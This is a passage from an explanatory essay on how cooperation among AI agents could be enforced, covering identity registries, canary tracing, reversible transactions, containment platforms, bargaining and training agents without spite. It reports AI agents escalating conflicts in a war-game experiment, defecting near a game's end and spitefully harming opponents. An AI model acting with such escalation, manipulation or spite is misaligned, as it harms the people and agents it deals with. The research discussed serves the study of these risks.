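Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for external systems that shape how agents deal with one another and with people. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras rather than driving lessons. One part, identity binding, would link an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when necessary. Banks and many websites already identify their users, but when Chan and colleagues wrote, no comparable system covered dealings between agents.

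*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigator plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will process it, and the company that supplies the agent searches for it. Simple canaries were almost always detectable when nobody tried to remove them. More elaborate ones survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. The method needs the supplier's help, so it is unlikely to trace an agent that someone runs entirely on a private computer.

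Some enforcement tools are also in use. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that transfers assets when agreed conditions are met. It can enforce a promise between two agents, but only about things the ledger can record or reliably check. In September 2026, NVIDIA launched a platform that confines each agent to a closed environment and can quarantine any agent that tries to leave.

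Banks can reverse fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues suggest extending this to agents' actions. Two users could let their agents trade on condition that an independent third party may cancel the deal if one agent has manipulated the other. This would settle some disputes between organisations without a lawsuit. However, nobody can reverse a physical injury, and owners may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect others to undo the damage. Reversal alone is also a weak deterrent. An agent that gains 10 by cheating and loses it one time in four still expects to keep 7.5, so the institution has to add a penalty.

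Blycha and colleagues describe the most ambitious legal proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Each agent would carry computer-readable legal terms, and software would check its acts against them in real time. A "legal kill switch" could immediately end the responsible party's authority over the agent. Blycha and colleagues want registration to become a condition of taking part in the economy, but they list the governance of the registry, agents outside the system and the lack of empirical tests among the unsolved problems.

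Törnberg offers seven general principles for AI institutions. The three most relevant to enforcement are that participants should contribute to the services they use, that authority should be open to challenge, and that humans should set the goals. He also runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles. The people or organisations behind the agents earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. The journal records decisions in a public log. MoltJournal shows that such an institution can be built, but Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses that still need testing.

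| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of fraudulent payments | In use | Banks |
| Smart contracts | In use for a limited range of deals | The parties set the terms, and the program carries them out |
| Closed environments for agents | In use | Organisations that run agents |
| Tracing through suppliers | Tested on real agents | Companies that supply agents |
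| MoltJournal | Running as an experiment | Törnberg |
| AULA | Design | A registry whose governance is unsettled |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why these tools do not yet provide a common enforcer. One organisation can control all the agents it runs. Several organisations can agree on rules for a shared marketplace, but none can control the whole system alone. The open internet has no central authority. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents there may deal with one another often and still have no shared way to resolve disputes. In the replacement argument, p can be high inside a company, moderate in a marketplace and close to zero between strangers.

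### Repeated dealing without an enforcer

Agents that expect to meet again may not need an institution, because a cheat can lose more in trust than it gains, as in the example of the Nuer families. If an agent gains 10 by cheating now but loses 5 in every later dealing, two more dealings cancel the gain. The victim can impose this loss without being vindictive, simply by refusing to trade with a known cheat. In CoopEval, repetition alone raised cooperation substantially.

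Repeated dealing deters cheating less well when the stakes vary. If an agent could gain 1,000 by cheating once, it would need to expect 200 more dealings, at the same loss of 5 each, for the losses to match the gain. Repeated dealing also fails when agents can see that it will soon end. In the market game that Yao and colleagues ran, one agent that had held its sales at 3.75 raised them to 4.5 in the ninth round of ten. In the last round an agent sold 5.25, the most profitable reply to its opponent. The problem would be worse if agents could easily take new identities, because a cheat could return as a stranger. Repeated dealing can therefore replace an enforcer among established partners, but strangers who may never meet again need some other protection.

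### Agents of rival states

AI agents that work for rival states would have no common power above them, as in Hobbes's condition of war. A state could let an international body judge disputes between trading agents, but would be far less likely to let that body disable its military agents.

These are also the agents whose conflicts could do the most harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight countries. All five models they tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available.

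The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering caused by AI, is studying safe Pareto improvements, which need no superior power. The parties change how they bargain so that each does better than it otherwise would have, whatever its original strategy. Suppose two AI systems dispute something worth 100. If talks fail, they will fight, which destroys 60 and leaves each with 20 on average. They could agree in advance to divide the whole 100 in the proportions the fight would have produced. Each would then expect 50, and neither would have gained bargaining power over the other. Blood money worked in a similar way when a family accepted payment instead of a second death.

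An agreement that makes failure less harmful can also make the parties bolder. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the temptation to make higher demands among the reasons an agent might refuse such an agreement. An agent may also want to look aggressive, or the two sides may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Each side must also be able to make commitments the other believes, which is hard for rivals with no common enforcer.

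### An enforcer that abuses its power

An institution strong enough to punish any agent could also punish innocent ones. If it does so with probability r, offending raises an agent's chance of punishment by only p − r, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − r)F ≥ g. With F at 40 and g at 10, if a court punishes 25 percent of offenders and 5 percent of innocent agents, offending raises the expected penalty by 8, which is less than the gain of 10. At the same error rate, the court would have to punish 30 percent of offenders to deter. A court that punished both groups equally often would not deter at all.

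Chan and colleagues discuss TrustARC, a private company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those without its certificate, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from one. A registry of AI agents could fail in the same way, or its owners could use it to exclude competitors. Linking agents to people would also give whoever held the records a way to identify whistleblowers.

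Törnberg recommends published reasons for decisions and independent appeals, but he admits that appeals can repeat the original bias. These dangers are a better argument for dividing and limiting the power to punish than for vindictive agents, which also punish the innocent and offer no appeal.

### Training agents without spite

It might be simpler to build agents with no wish for revenge. Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, define spite as a motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want for its own sake. Vengefulness is one kind of spite, but developers may still want agents to punish someone to change future behaviour, which isn't spite.

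An agent's motive for harming an opponent is hard to infer from its behavior. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports a game in which the model Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating. After an aggressive move by its opponent, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. The paper calls this envy, but it could also have been revenge or an attempt to discourage further aggression, and this is only one example.

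Macé and colleagues describe three ways spite could arise besides the advantage of being feared. An agent might learn it in contests where harming others improves its own result, or by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. It might also learn to punish for a good reason and then punish in cases where that reason doesn't apply.

Competitions create the first of these incentives when they reward the highest rank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a hypothetical case in which a player can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without any loss to itself. A player who only wanted points would have no reason to do this, but one who wanted to rank first would, and might even accept a small loss to do so. The paper proposes splitting the players into two groups. Each player competes only against members of the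 other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own. Hurting an opponent then does nothing for a player's rank, although the organisers learn less about each strategy because it meets about half as many opponents.

Developers could also judge agents by their own scores instead of by whether they beat others, and remove examples of pointless retaliation from the training data. These measures may take little effort, but ordinary training can miss a vindictive disposition. If everyone cooperates because they fear severe retaliation, no agent has to carry out its threat, so training never penalises the threat's severity. A successful enforcement institution could hide vindictiveness in the same way, by leaving agents with no wrongs to avenge.

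An agent without spite may also get worse deals from opponents who no longer fear it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because opponents often won't know how spiteful an agent is or will have already settled on their own strategy. That is plausible for strangers, but less convincing where many people use the same well-known model and opponents can study its behaviour beforehand.

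The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved from detecting traits such as spitefulness and punitiveness towards preventing them. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed ways to identify and measure the properties that make AI systems prone to catastrophic conflict. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now concentrates on how such traits arise in language models and how training can steer them. One technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model shows less of it when the instruction is absent. The Center later found that similar instructions could still bring the trait back.

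Even a reliable technique would protect people only from agents whose developers used it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested developers build them independently. A developer who expects other agents to cheat and has no institution to turn to would still have reason to build an agent that retaliates.
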